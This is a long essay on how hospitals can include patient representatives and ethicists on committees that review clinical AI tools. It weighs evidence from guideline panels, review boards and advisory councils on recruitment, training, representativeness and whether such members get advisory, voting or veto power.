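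Some of the differences between patients and professionals seem fairly stable. *What are the top priorities of patients and clinicians*, a later study of heart care in Quebec, also found that clinicians gave more weight than patients to bringing in other health professionals and to promoting healthy habits. Patients may worry that new people on the team will disrupt their care. If such differences recur, an AI committee could learn about some of them from earlier research and save its patient representatives' time for questions that nobody has studied.

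### Whether patients raise anything new

A study of neurology guideline panels provides a closer test of whether patients notice things that professionals miss. In July 2016 the American Academy of Neurology began a guideline on amyloid PET, a brain scan that detects a protein associated with Alzheimer's disease. Armstrong, Mullins and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of patient involvement on clinical practice guideline development*, had two panels of eight people draft the guideline's questions on the same day, in identical rooms one floor apart.

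One panel included a person with mild cognitive impairment, that person's spouse, the spouse of someone with dementia, and an advocate from the Alzheimer's Association. On the other, physicians without expertise in the subject filled those four seats. Everyone received the same three pages of reading and the same training before the researchers randomly assigned the physicians to the panels.

The two panels raised largely similar questions, benefits and harms. For example, both thought of depression after a correct diagnosis and of people losing their jobs or insurance. They differed mainly in the outcomes they wanted to study. The physicians-only panel asked whether the scan could predict a later diagnosis of Alzheimer's dementia. The mixed panel asked about the chance of impairment after 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 years, and about how fast a patient would decline. The patient had told the panel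 about needing this kind of information to plan the rest of their life.

The choice of time points is a good example of what a patient can add, but the physicians on the mixed panel also helped make it. The physicians-only panel also had ideas that would have suited a patient. It alone proposed a tool to help patients and doctors decide together, and it listed costs and quality of life among the outcomes to study, but it failed to write plain-language versions of its questions.

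Each panel therefore produced something the other lacked, but without a second physicians-only panel, it is impossible to tell how much of the difference came from the patients. The transcripts make a patient's influence on the time points plausible, because the patient kept returning to the subject. But the researchers knew which panel was which when they compared them. Armstrong and colleagues say their findings raise the question of whether guidelines written without patients are acceptable for use, but one pair of meetings is limited evidence for so broad a concern.

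The mixed panel took 4 hours and 11 minutes, 43% longer than the physician panel's 2 hours and 55 minutes. The patient, the two caregivers and the advocate had half the seats on the mixed panel but spoke only 14% of the words. The physicians in the equivalent seats on the other panel also spoke 14%, so the low share doesn't show that doctors talked over the lay members. The facilitator and the experts did most of the talking on both panels.

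The panels' discussions differed more than the questions did. The mixed panel spent longer on why a diagnosis matters to families, and one caregiver described seeing seven doctors before her husband was diagnosed. The patient and the advocate wanted the guideline to reach family doctors as well as neurologists. The physicians-only panel spent longer on how the scan works and what to compare it with. If an AI committee has an hour for each tool, time spent on patients' experiences could leave less for technical faults, so the hospital might need a separate technical review.

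Technical difficulty is not a strong reason to dismiss this study, because a brain scan that predicts dementia raises many of the same questions as a model that predicts deterioration, including how often it is wrong and what to do about the result. After a few pages of reading and some training, people without medical expertise made useful comments on what the scan should be able to show them.

Timing is a bigger obstacle. The patient influenced what researchers would try to predict and over how many years, but in hospital AI the developer normally makes those choices long before a committee sees the product. A hospital building its own model could ask patients whether they would rather have a warning 6 hours ahead or a less reliable one 24 hours ahead, while one buying a finished alert can only ask whether the vendor's choice is good enough.

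Hospitals can also combine seats for patients with a wider consultation. Armstrong, Gronseth and colleagues (2019), in *Participation and consultation engagement strategies have complementary roles*, examined both approaches on the same dementia guideline and concluded that the two complement each other.

### Whether services or patients benefit

Neither study measured effects on patient care. Boivin and colleagues could not say whether different priorities led to different services, and Armstrong and colleagues looked only at the questions a guideline would cover. Lowe and colleagues reviewed the randomised trials to find out whether having patients on decision-making groups improves services. They did the review for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. *When healthcare consumers (patients, carers and family members) and healthcare providers work*, Cochrane's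 2021 summary of the results, covers studies published up to April 2019.

The reviewers looked for trials in which patients or carers met regularly with professionals, contributed as equals and made actual decisions about services. They found five, with 16,257 service users and at least 469 providers. Two compared a partnership with usual practice, and three compared a larger programme with and without a partnership. The partnerships had little in common. One helped to train first-year doctors in patient safety, another coordinated patients' discharge from hospital, and others worked on public health or reducing deaths among mothers and newborns.

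The reviewers could not draw a firm conclusion. Two trials compared partnerships with usual practice, but only one measured changes to services, and it reported the results for just one of its groups. In the other three trials, partnerships seemed to make little or no difference to services or to how users rated them, but the reviewers had very low certainty in this evidence. No trial measured whether changes to services matched what users wanted, which is one of the main reasons for involving them. None compared one kind of partnership with another, so the review cannot help a hospital choose between a patient seat and a trained panel.

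If researchers cannot show that patients on planning groups improve ordinary services, a hospital cannot assume that patients on its AI committee will improve its software. It also cannot rule out a benefit, because five small and very different trials could easily miss a real one.

Most other evidence is weaker. *The impact of patient advisors on healthcare outcomes*, a systematic review, rates the Quebec trial as the most rigorous study it found. It also lists ten studies that describe how advisers themselves benefited. Teenagers on a children's hospital council, for instance, improved their organisational skills, but this does not show that the hospital made better decisions.

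### What community members do on review boards

Institutional review boards are the older bodies most similar to AI committees, because they also review technical proposals before work begins. US federal rules require each board to have at least one member whose main concerns are not scientific and at least one with no connection to the institution. One person can meet both requirements. Boards usually call these people community members.

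For *The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards* (2012), Lidz, Simon and colleagues observed and recorded 17 board meetings at large medical research centers. They also interviewed 15 community members and 152 other members and staff. A board typically assigns each application to one or more reviewers, who read it closely and lead the discussion. Community members were seldom the primary reviewer and were hesitant to take on that role. As second or third reviewers, they were less active than other members in those roles.

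Community members played a much greater part when they had no assigned role, and they then talked more than other members about what the consent form told participants. When they did review an application, they focused more than others on confidentiality. Lidz and colleagues concluded that community members offered a nonscientific view of the study under review more than they represented a community. Some community members do not offer a nonscientific view either. Butcher (2020), in *Community Member's Perspective*, describes joining a board as a community member after more than 50 years as a research scientist.

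Many scientists on these boards are quiet too. *The Silent Majority* (Candilis, Lidz and colleagues, 2012) looked at meetings at eight leading research centers and found that chairs and primary reviewers contributed a great deal and other members little. As on the dementia panels, a person's role in the meeting seems to explain much of how often they speak. A hospital that wants to hear more from a patient on its AI committee could give them a defined task, but the hesitation that Lidz and colleagues observed suggests that the task should not be full responsibility for reviewing a tool unless the patient has a lot of support.

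Community members seem best suited to working on consent forms. In *Nonscientist IRB Members at the NIH*, a survey at the main US agency for medical research, nearly three quarters of the nonscientists who replied considered consent forms their primary duty. *The role of community advisory boards in community-based HIV clinical trials* describes Tanzanian boards whose members also spent most of their effort on consent forms, simplifying the language and advising on local culture.

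*Institutional Review Board Community Members* (Klitzman, 2012) gives the best evidence that lay members' work can alter a decision. Klitzman interviewed 46 chairs, administrators and members from 34 US institutions between 2007 and 2009. One chair said that the board gave extra weight to community members' opinions on whether to postpone an application, and that an unclear consent form was reason enough to postpone one. The chair explained that because doctors know all the words in a form, they find it hard to read it the way someone with little education would.

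Other boards used community members just for show or asked them to read only the form. Klitzman's interviews show how practice varied, but not how many decisions changed. They mostly record what people who run boards think of community members, since only one of the 46 interviewees was a nonscientific member.

Even when community members change a decision, they may not be raising an issue the board would have missed. Relias Media's *Recordings of IRB meetings show gaps in discussions* explains that federal rules already require boards to consider informed consent, confidentiality, risks, benefits and the fair selection of participants. Community members mainly help a board do one of these required jobs better, which is valuable because a scientist could easily approve a consent form that participants would not understand.

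The topics community members raise may also differ from their main concerns. Klitzman cites a survey by Rothstein and Phuong in which members from outside the institution were less likely than doctors and nurses on the same kind of board to list confidentiality as a very important concern. But Lidz and colleagues saw community members raise it more than other reviewers did. The community members in the two studies may have differed, but someone who cannot follow the statistics might well talk about privacy because they feel able to judge it.

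This pattern probably carries over to AI, but a hospital that turns on a deterioration alert for ordinary care usually has no consent form for a patient to read. The committee's papers may consist of accuracy figures and a description of how the software connects to the medical record, which lay members find hardest. To get the same kind of help that review boards get, the hospital would have to give patients similar material, such as the wording of a notice about AI, the script for a nurse responding to an alarm, or a plain account of what happens when the software is wrong.

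The difference in status between lay members and experts would also carry over to AI committees. In an earlier survey by Sengupta and Lo, which Klitzman summarises, 88% of 32 lay members had at times felt intimidated or disrespected by the scientists on their board, and 78% wanted more education, even though 72% had advanced degrees. Klitzman found that most community members got little or no orientation, and one interviewee recalled being advised to do what everyone else was doing. Stanford's patients get training, but a hospital that adds patients to an existing AI committee without training them could easily repeat the boards' mistake.

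Boards have also used community members in ways that the rules did not intend. One chair praised clergy on the board who helped recruit participants by telling their congregations about the researchers' good work. Klitzman warns that this can create a conflict of interest. A hospital might likewise be tempted to use the patients on its AI committee to reassure other patients about a tool the committee is supposed to scrutinise.

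### When few members understand the technology

A community member reviewing a drug trial usually has colleagues who understand drug trials, but may not have colleagues who understand AI when reviewing an AI study. *Exploring the operational challenges of navigating ethical oversight* drew on interviews with 25 members and staff of ten Tanzanian research ethics committees, which now receive AI studies as well as other research. The 15 members interviewed included five doctors, three lawyers, a vet and only one information technologist.

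The committees could check that an application was complete, but the head of one committee's office said evaluating an algorithm for fairness or bias was "beyond our capacity". Most training still dealt with conventional research, and the offices' written procedures did not mention AI. Committees often turned to outside technical advisers, whose busy schedules delayed reviews.

The researchers interviewed people about their experiences but did not observe meetings, so the study cannot show what lay members contributed. One member thought that having priests, social workers and scientists together led to better decisions, but that member was judging their own committee. The interviews took place between October 2023 and June 2024, before current language models were available, and a current model could explain much of an AI study to any of these members.

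The study does raise a doubt about how to apply the older research, because a pharmacist who can critique a drug trial may be as much a layperson on AI as the priest. A patient could be less nervous about asking a basic question when half the committee may also want the answer, but possibly nobody in the room can answer it. The dementia panel had physicians who knew the scan well, and the patient's comments were useful partly because those physicians could turn them into questions that research could answer. Large US hospitals with their own data scientists can probably do the same. A small hospital that relies on the vendor for explanations would get less from the same patient.

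### Workload, legal power and reversing a decision

The table compares the older bodies with hospital AI committees. The entries for AI committees are generalisations, since hospitals set them up differently.

| Body | Technical difficulty for a lay member | Number of items | Power | Reversing a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec priority groups | Low, since the indicators describe ordinary care | 37 indicators in one exercise | Choices enter the health center's contract | The center can choose new priorities later |
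| Guideline panel | High, but with experts on hand | One topic over a long period | Recommendations that doctors may ignore | The panel can revise the guideline |
| Institutional review board | High, but with experts on hand | A few full reviews a month | Can forbid a study | The board can stop a study but cannot undo harm to participants |
| Hospital AI committee | High, sometimes with few experts | From a handful of tools a year to many | Whatever the hospital grants | Often easy in software, harder once staff and contracts have changed |

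Review boards keep their workload manageable by sending few studies to a full meeting. *IRB Review Times and User Satisfaction* (Feldman, Devine and Merrill, 2026) reports that the full board at Boston University's medical campus reviewed 9 new studies in the third quarter of 2026, while 32 had a faster review and 81 were exempt. A community member who attended every meeting would therefore have discussed about 7% of the new studies, or three a month.

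Three a month is close to the one ethics assessment a month that Stanford planned, so lay members could cope with a similar number of AI tools. But someone has to decide which tools get a full discussion. Review boards sort studies mainly by the risk to participants, and a hospital that did the same might send a diagnostic model to the committee and approve an appointment-scheduling program without a full discussion. Patients may have stronger opinions about the scheduling program, as the case of the double-booked clinic slots suggests.

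The boards' legal power to disapprove a study matters even more for interpreting the evidence. UCSF's *Resources IRB Members* lists this power among members' rights, along with sending someone to observe how researchers obtain consent. When a community member persuades a board that a form is unclear, the researchers have to rewrite it or give up the study. If a member raised the same objection on an AI committee that only advises, the hospital could still carry on. Klitzman's example of the postponed applications therefore applies only to AI committees that can delay a tool.

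Federal rules also protect the community member's seat, whereas a hospital can usually drop the patient position on its AI committee if it finds the patient inconvenient. Guideline panels fall between the two. Armstrong and colleagues cite a finding that only 8% of US guideline developers required patients on their panels. *Patient involvement in the development of clinical practice guidelines in Germany* (Pfisterer‐Heise, Orduhan and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2018 study in which 58% of guidelines had included a patient and 56% had given one a vote. Lay people can evidently vote on technical medical questions without halting the process, which answers a common worry about giving them a vote on AI.

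Hospital AI differs from research most in how easily a decision can be reversed. A participant can't undo taking a dangerous drug, so a review board has to hear from the community member before the study begins. A hospital can raise an alert's threshold in an afternoon, so it is still useful for a patient to point out a month after launch that the alarms frighten people at night. Missing a patient's concern at approval is therefore less serious, as long as patients can still reach the committee afterwards.

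The older research offers little help with that later stage. The Quebec patients' involvement ended once the groups had set priorities, and the dementia panels' work ended with drafting questions. In Rothstein and Phuong's survey, outside members were less likely than doctors and nurses to regard oversight after approval as very important. The Tanzanian committees had no working system for such oversight, and the head of one office called monitoring AI studies after approval "nearly impossible" with the staff and money available. None of these studies tested having patients help monitor a hospital's AI.

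Some AI decisions are also hard to undo. A hospital cannot retrieve what a vendor has learned from its patients' records, and if it has laid off its medical typists, it cannot easily switch off the software that replaced them. On such decisions, an AI committee is in much the same position as a review board and would need to hear from patients before the hospital signs the contract.

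## Whom patient representatives and ethicists speak for

A hospital that wants to consult patients before it signs a contract should choose them according to what it wants to learn. Suppose a woman whose husband deteriorated on a ward joins the committee considering a deterioration alert. She might say that nobody told the family why a nurse had come running, which is personal experience. She might say that patients at this hospital would accept 17 false alarms to catch one more case, which is a claim about the views of a wider group. Or she might ask why the hospital is buying software when it could hire another night nurse, which is an outsider's judgement that she could offer without having been on the ward.

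| What the member offers | Whom to choose | How to tell whether it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Personal experience | People who have had the care that the tool will change, including care that went badly | They describe something true that staff did not know |
| The views of a wider group | People whom the group chose, or who resemble it and stay in touch with it | Their account matches a survey of the group |
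| An outsider's judgement | People with no stake in the tool and few ties to the staff | They ask questions that staff had stopped asking |

The same person can be a good choice for one purpose and a poor one for another. A retired nurse with heart failure knows the ward as both nurse and patient but is hardly an outsider. Someone who has campaigned on medical privacy for years might ask excellent questions and still be a poor judge of how much most patients care about it.

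### What it means to represent patients

Dukhanin, Feeser and colleagues (2019), in *Who represents me?*, asked 42 patients and caregivers in Baltimore what they would expect of a patient and family advisory council. Their health care organisation, part of Johns Hopkins, already had a council, but most of them had never heard of it. Often they first asked who was on it, and they wanted to be able to contact the members. When the moderator of the last focus group suggested that eight volunteers would have no time to field complaints, participants replied that in that case they "shouldn't be there".

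Dukhanin and colleagues interpret these answers using the political theorist Hanna Pitkin's four types of representation. Representation is formal when people authorise someone to act for them, for instance in an election, and descriptive when the representative resembles them. It is symbolic when the people represented accept the person as their representative, and substantive when the person advances their interests. A council that matched a hospital's patients exactly by age and race would represent them descriptively in those respects, but it could do so without any of them knowing it existed and without improving anything for them.

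Theorists also distinguish delegates, who act on the stated preferences of the people they represent, from trustees, who follow their own judgement. On the alert committee, a delegate would find out how many false alarms patients would tolerate and argue for that number even if she disagreed. A trustee would listen to the nurses and data scientists and then make up her own mind. The Baltimore participants seemed to want delegates. But in separate interviews with leaders and patient representatives at such organisations, the researchers also heard the view that members are not representatives and simply contribute their own experience.

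AI panels are seldom set up to include delegates, meaning members whom a group chooses and instructs. Four members of Stanford's panel can say what worries them about a tool, but no group of patients chose them or told them what to say. Their comments are useful as experience and judgement, but presenting them as what patients want would be an overstatement.

### How hospitals find their members

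Hospitals find most of their advisers through their own staff. *Key Learnings for Strengthening Partnerships* (Dokken, Dardess and Johnson, 2021) reports a survey of US children's hospitals, 166 of which gave valid answers. Of these, 97% used referrals from staff or clinicians, and far fewer recruited through community organisations. Only 20% said it was "definitely" true that their advisers reflected the community's race and ethnicity. Fewer than a third had patients or relatives on a health information technology committee, probably the closest the survey came to covering AI oversight.

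A nurse who suggests a parent for the council knows that the parent can describe a bad night clearly. But nurses also tend to think of parents who are often there and easy to talk to, and even a moderate tendency matters on a small panel. Suppose a fifth of patients at a hypothetical hospital speak little English, and staff are a quarter as likely to suggest one of them as anyone else. These patients would make up about 6% of referrals, and a panel of ten would have a 55% chance of including none of them, compared with 11% if staff suggested everyone equally.

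Massachusetts is the only US state that requires all its acute care and rehabilitation hospitals to have a patient and family advisory council. The Betsy Lehman Center's *Patient and Family Advisory Councils in Massachusetts* (2025) analyses 51 councils' annual reports, in which 33 hospitals described recruitment, diversity or representation as a major challenge. About half the councils still judged that their own membership matched the hospital's patients "well" or "very well". One hospital used a feedback survey sent to more than 3,000 patients to ask about joining, and gained seven members. Even in this successful effort, fewer than 1 in 400 patients joined, and those who did are presumably not typical of the rest.

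Patient representatives may differ from the public more in education than in race. *What motivates patients and caregivers to engage in health research* describes 255 patients, caregivers and community members who worked as partners on US research projects. Of these, 13% were Black, close to the national share, but almost 70% had a college or postgraduate degree, far more than among US adults. Research partners are not council members, so the figures are only suggestive. A hospital that checked only the racial makeup of its AI panel could still end up with a panel of graduates, who might not notice that an AI-drafted message is too hard to read.

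The way meetings are run can exclude people who have already joined. Casillas, Beck and colleagues (2024), in *Hospital Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Efforts*, held focus groups with 17 advisers from under-represented groups at children's hospitals. Some described meetings held during working hours, at times that suited the staff. One found it hard to follow an interpreter and a live conversation at once. Three of the four people in the Spanish-speaking focus group belonged to a council that works in Spanish, and participants valued its understanding of their families and religion as well as the language. A member with a developmental disability received papers early and could comment after the meeting, which would help almost anyone reading about an AI tool for the first time.

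### The patients most exposed to error

Jaiswal, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Perspective on patient and non-academic partner engagement for the responsible integration of language models*, describe how patients helped them build MARVIN, a chatbot for people with HIV. They conclude that people who are very ill, or who are under intense pressure as caregivers, are often the least able to take part. Women were also underrepresented among the chatbot's early testers. The team suspects this was because it relied on clinic referrals and required testers to use Facebook Messenger.

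Some patients are missing from both the data that trained the model and the patient panel. Health Populi, a health care blog, summarises an account by John Halamka of Mayo Clinic Platform of the "algorithmically underserved". They include people without electronic records, often because they have no regular doctor, and people from groups too small for an algorithm to learn much about. People with no regular doctor also have no doctor to nominate them for the panel.

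Some of the patients a deterioration alert fails will die, so the committee can never hear from them. Only their relatives can describe what happened, and they may not want to return to the hospital. Richards, Poirier and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reflections on patient engagement by patient partners* that meeting in the hospital where something happened can retraumatise a person. Holding the meeting elsewhere is an easy remedy, but organisers may overlook it.

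### What training does to a patient member

*Whose voices?*, a paper on patient involvement in planning English health services, cites a "Catch-22" described by Learmonth and colleagues, in which lay people have to be ordinary to represent their community, but ordinary people lack the skills to do so effectively. Training gives them the skills but may also turn them into quasi-professionals who support managers' interests over the community's.

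Researchers who work with patients have made similar complaints. In *A little more conversation please?*, a set of interviews about clinical trials, one lead researcher said that experienced contributors become "less and less like the population the more engaged they become". The panel in *Early-career researchers’ views on ethical dimensions of patient engagement in research* thought the most pressing issue was the small number of sought-after patients who move from project to project.

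However, some of the lead researchers on those trials had also struggled with unprepared contributors, including one preoccupied with getting better care for themselves. *EUPATI and Patients in Medicines Research and Development* cites Staley's reply that lay people's views complement those of technical experts. Lay people know what research would help them and how to explain the results to others like them. They can learn technical concepts, such as what a false positive is, without forgetting their experiences as patients, such as being woken at 4 a.m.

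*The Rise of the Consucrat*, by de Leeuw, coins the term "consucrat" for consumer representatives inside the health bureaucracy and says they must master its unwritten rules to be effective. One response, *Patient, Public, Consumer, and Community Engagement*, adds that a well-connected representative may be better able to stand up to professionals. Another, *Consucrats Have Agency*, says the debate about members' competence distracts from the organisational structures that hold them back.

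Training affects the three contributions differently, so both sides have a point. Members keep their experience but may learn to share less of it. In *Epistemic justice in public involvement and engagement*, one member of the public described learning to stay relevant and not "talk about Bob's cat". But when a hospital reviews a new tool, nobody yet knows what is relevant, and a useful remark about the alarm waking the man in the next bed might seem off-topic.

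Training also makes members' opinions better informed and therefore less typical, which is a problem only if someone reports them as typical. The outsider's judgement is most at risk, probably more from years of friendly meetings than from a course on AI. A member who has seen how hard the data team worked may stop asking whether the hospital needs the tool.

The evidence that members' views drift towards the staff's consists mostly of impressions. A hospital could measure the drift by surveying new members before their training and again each year. It would ask them, along with staff and untrained patients, a dozen questions, such as how many false alarms are tolerable and when patients should give consent. If members' answers moved towards the staff's, the hospital would have to ask members for their reasons to find out whether they had learned something or just got used to the staff.

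### What patient advocates say about taking part

Andrea Downing co-founded the Light Collective, a US nonprofit run by patients, after finding a security flaw in the Facebook groups where people with an inherited risk of cancer supported one another. She told the podcast Tradeoffs that in 2022 people began inviting her to meetings about AI as the patient on the panel. She realised that if she was the only patient in the room, "I can't represent everybody." The interviewer called this tokenism. She had also been excluded altogether, when groups writing early codes of conduct considered inviting the collective and decided against it. She said this was changing, and named two groups that had welcomed patients, one based at Duke and one at the National Academy of Medicine.

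Grace Cordovano, another advocate, heard a physicians' panel in March 2024 remark that "Clinical transformation with AI is easier without patients." She told Health Populi that she felt insulted on behalf of the patient communities working on AI. Working without patients may well be easier in the first few months of a project, which is part of the difficulty of including them.

The Light Collective responded by writing its own rules. *Patient Participation in AI for Health Curriculum* (Ostherr, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that 12 people met every two weeks from December 2023 to June 2024 and produced a list of seven AI rights for patients. One of these is patient-led governance, and PatientEngagementHIT reports that the group wants an independent body led by patients. Downing said that most of the co-authors were people of colour from organisations serving their communities. But all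 12 had already worked to make patients partners in research, so they were not typical patients. That matters if they claim to know what most patients want, but much less when they describe how organisers treated them.

Richards and colleagues, six Canadian patient partners with 78 years of combined experience, describe how patient partners are treated as a "check mark". Teams invited them to join grant applications just before the deadline, made decisions when they were absent, and stopped replying after they asked difficult questions. Some colleagues called their views biased and emotional. The examples are anonymous composites, so they show that such things happen but not how often.

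One adviser told Casillas and colleagues, "I think, frankly, we're a showpiece," and felt that the council wanted her to be articulate but quiet. Another adviser in the same study did not feel like a token. She was one of three mothers of colour on her council, which kept trying to recruit more, and having company seems to have helped.

A patient had a real chance to affect the decision if the committee discussed their objection and gave reasons for rejecting it, but not if everyone else had made up their minds before the patient was invited.

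### Ethicists on the payroll

Ethicists sit on these committees because they can analyse moral problems, not because they are typical patients. Doubts about them concern their independence, technical knowledge and mandate. The hospital or its university often employs them, so they assess tools that their colleagues propose and their employer may want. Their technical knowledge can be limited, and HEAL-AI's ethics staff, for example, rely on data scientists to explain the models. Patients did not choose the ethicists and cannot replace them.

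A critic could say that an ethicist supplies approval without scrutiny, since a hospital can advertise its ethics review whatever the review found. Ethics also has less force than law. *High-reward, high-risk technologies?* explains that legal rules come with possible sanctions, whereas following ethical principles is voluntary and no single organised set of them exists. A hospital's lawyer can tell the board that a plan is illegal, but an ethicist can only argue against it, and the hospital may be able to find another ethicist who disagrees.

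The argument for insiders is that they can find out things outsiders cannot and give advice that staff can use. The employee who told Stanford's interviewers about the idea of misusing a mortality model might have said nothing to an outside inspector. An insider also knows that advice to "monitor the tool" is useless unless it names someone with the time to do it.

This is a good reason to have insiders investigate, but a weaker reason to have them judge. The best evidence of independence is a written record of unwelcome findings. Stanford's published report on the artery disease software partly meets that standard. But the reviewers still recommended going ahead, so the report does not show what happens when ethicists oppose something their employer wants.

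### Lived experience as expertise

*Rethinking expertise in artificial intelligence ethics for global health* argues that the people most exposed to AI's harms have their own "moral expertise", a practical knowledge of how AI-influenced decisions burden people's lives. They gain it, for example, by appealing an insurer's refusal or by living with debt or a disability.

The paper's main example is a widely used algorithm that underestimated how ill Black patients were because it used past spending as a measure of need. The paper says affected communities could have pointed this out. This is partly convincing, since anyone who has gone without treatment because of the cost knows low spending does not mean good health. But affected communities could have objected only if the developers had told them that the model predicted spending, and it took a statistical study to show how large the error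 was.

The paper also responds to the objection that safety requires technical knowledge, arguing that such knowledge is necessary but insufficient. It answers the suggestion that professional advocates could speak for affected people by pointing to institutions' tendency to absorb and neutralise community input.

A patient representative's experience is specific to their own condition. In one of the Baltimore focus groups, a man with paraplegia doubted that any one patient could cover everybody's illness, and noted that people with quadriplegia cannot move as much as he can. Experience also does not settle disagreements between patients, such as whether an alert should wake people at night. An ethicist can help by setting out what each side assumes and speaking up for people who are not present, such as the patients a nurse leaves to answer a false alarm.

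Patients and ethicists are therefore poor substitutes for each other. Some health systems brought in ethics professionals who know the research on patients' opinions. This is a sensible stopgap, but past surveys cannot cover new problems. A patient with no training in ethics may also not see that a tool benefits one group while burdening another.

Mello and colleagues say that ethicists, clinicians and data scientists dominate AI governance. "Dominate" seems strong for ethicists, since only about a third of the institutions in the 2024 survey on generative AI reported involving one. To a patient, though, an ethicist who works for the hospital probably does look like another member of staff.

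### Better ways to choose and keep members

Reserved seats guarantee that a group is present. *Rethinking expertise* lists disabled people, refugees and the uninsured among the groups that should have them. For a deterioration alert, a hospital might reserve one seat for a relative of someone who died after a late response and another for a patient who needs an interpreter. One seat per group puts its holder in Downing's position. Two would be better, but a panel of ten would then have room for only five groups.

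Random selection stops staff from choosing people they find agreeable. *Rethinking expertise* suggests that community organisations nominate candidates and a lottery picks among them. But a lottery can seat only people who can be reached and who accept. Dukhanin and colleagues phoned 169 patients in random order, all of whom had said in an earlier survey that they were willing to share more of their views. Of these, 33 agreed to join a focus group, 26 refused and 110 were not immediately reachable. If patients who speak little English were a quarter as likely as others to be reached and accept, a lottery would produce the same 6% as the biased referrals. A lottery works better when combined with reserved seats.

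Fixed terms limit how far members can grow to resemble staff. Almost half the Massachusetts councils have no fixed terms, and most of the others set three-year terms. Fixed terms also force good members to leave. Nine of the 17 advisers whom Casillas and colleagues interviewed had served for more than five years, and they came from the groups that hospitals find hardest to recruit. Staggering the terms reduces the effect of these departures. A panel of nine that replaced three members a year would always have three people in their first year and three in their third.

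Appointment from outside the hospital helps ethicists most. Two hospitals could swap ethicists for a few reviews a year, so that the person assessing each tool understands hospitals but does not answer to the one buying it. Vendors would have to agree to share confidential papers with the visiting ethicist. For patients, the obvious outside body is a patient organisation, whose supporters can withdraw if it represents them badly. However, *Representation in participatory health care decision‐making* notes that these organisations increasingly send skilled professionals, some of whom are not patients.

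Paying members widens the range of people who can afford to serve. IPFCC's *Strategically Advancing Patient and Family Advisory Councils in New York State Hospitals* (2018) lists childcare, transport, language services and even stipends among the practices of the best councils. Yet 64% of the children's hospitals that Dokken and colleagues surveyed had no annual budget for their council. Richards and colleagues have heard the objection that payment would make patients less impartial, but the same objection would apply to salaried staff. A participant in Baltimore raised a better version of it, asking whether a council that took even its pencils from Johns Hopkins could be independent. Another suggested disclosing the support in a newsletter. A flat fee for each meeting, which members keep whatever they say, probably threatens independence less than a manager's power to decline to renew their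 seats.

Members can speak for a wider group only if they have some link back to other patients. Elections would be the purest form of this link, but Dukhanin and colleagues point out that many health systems have no stable electorate, because patients come and go. Open meetings could conflict with confidentiality, but panel members can ask other patients about false alarms without revealing anything about a vendor's product. A panel with access to a group like Duke's survey volunteers could send it one question before each review. If most of the panel wanted the sensitive setting and 70% of respondents preferred the strict one, the panel would have to explain the difference to the committee. It might have a good reason, such as a fact about the ward that the question left out.

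## What authority the advice carries and which tools it reaches

A hospital can ignore a patient panel's advice to its AI committee, even when the panel gives excellent reasons. The panel's influence depends largely on whether anyone has to respond to it and whether its members can hold back a tool. Many tools never come before a panel.

### After the report is delivered

At Stanford Health Care, the ethicists and the patients on the panel only advise the Data Science Executive Committee, which makes the decision. HEAL-AI does not mention the committee having to respond to their recommendations or the ethics team later checking whether staff carried them out. Both may still happen informally. Some recommendations probably take effect before the committee meets, because the ethics team coaches the proposers. This is good for patients but makes the advice hard to trace, since a proposer who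 changes a plan after a phone call may not record why.

A panel's report might suggest that a deterioration alert should not wake anyone at night until a nurse has looked at the patient's chart. If the committee approves the alert "subject to the report's recommendations", someone has to write the rule into the ward's protocol, train the night staff, and check six months later how often nurses opened the chart first. Record systems generally log this, so the check might take an analyst an afternoon. But if the approval doesn't name someone to do it, it probably won't be done, and the panel will assume that the hospital took its advice.

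Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026) write in *AI Safety in Health Systems* that clear accountability for each tool is "often lacking in practice". Their paper is based on discussions with health systems, developers and regulators. They want hospitals to name the people who put safeguards in place, review monitoring results and manage new versions, and the person accountable for final safety decisions. If possible, the team overseeing a tool should share no members with the team introducing it. The hospital also has to reassign these duties when people change jobs, because recommendations can otherwise get lost.

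Duke Health already has much of what a hospital would need to track patients' recommendations. Each AI tool there has a clinical owner and a model owner. When a patient safety report is flagged as involving AI, a clinical reviewer and a member of the governance team join the investigation. Other concerns, such as unfairness or a poor fit with the way staff work, go into a separate repository. A hospital could record its patients' recommendations in a similar repository, each with an owner, a deadline and the committee's answer. Joyce and colleagues do not report that Duke does this.

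Requiring a reply to each recommendation would add little work. If a report makes eight recommendations and each reply takes 15 minutes to write, the committee's staff spend two hours on them. The hospital could still disagree with the panel, but a reply such as "we rejected this because only two nurses work at night" would give the panel a specific reason it could challenge.

### Advice, a vote or a veto

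A purely advisory role has some advantages. Advisers can say what they think without having to defend the final decision, and an ethicist who never voted for a tool may find it easier to criticise it a year later. Responsibility stays with the executives, who control the budget and answer to the hospital's board. But the executives can ignore the advice without consequence and still announce that patients took part in the review.

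Giving a patient representative a vote changes few outcomes on a large committee. Suppose a committee of 25 decides by simple majority and has one patient member, and each of the other 24 has a 70% chance of supporting any given tool, independently of the rest. The patient's vote decides the outcome only if the others split 12 to 12, which happens about 2% of the time. Two patients who always voted together would decide about 5% of outcomes. Real members influence one another, and many committees work by consensus, so a persuasive patient could matter far more than this. The vote may be most valuable for what usually comes with it, such as the full papers, attendance for the whole discussion and the right to have a dissent recorded.

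The powers of the whole committee matter at least as much as one member's vote. CommonSpirit Health, a system of 150 hospitals, has a 25-member committee with people from technology, clinical care, ethics, mission and finance. The list of members' fields does not mention patients. According to the American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026), the committee dropped an AI scribe vendor during contract renegotiations after the vendor could not meet CommonSpirit's requirements on the use of patient data. The ethics members therefore share in decisions that can end a contract, although a privacy lawyer might have raised the same objection.

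HealthLeaders reports that Providence, another large health system, has a data ethics council under its chief ethicist. The council works alongside an AI guardrails group under the chief data officer and an information protection committee under the chief information security officer. A separate council lets ethicists set their own agenda, but its influence on tools depends on what happens when the ethicist and the chief data officer disagree.

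A veto is the strongest protection. At Barts Health, either public member of the data access committee can apparently stop a project, so applicants have good reason to take those members' concerns seriously from the start.

The main argument against vetoes is that several together can stall a project. *Data and data privacy impact assessments in the context of AI research* (Gilbert, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) reports on a UK workshop about getting AI projects approved in the NHS. Different officers or committees each assessed part of the risk, with no clear order among them. Sometimes the safety and data protection reviewers each waited for the other, which the paper calls "governance grid-lock". One participant said it was easier to run the first human study of a new drug than to evaluate an AI product already approved for sale. At least one author is affiliated with an AI company, and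 people who had struggled with approvals asked for the workshop, so the paper may give more weight to delay than to any harm the approvals prevented.

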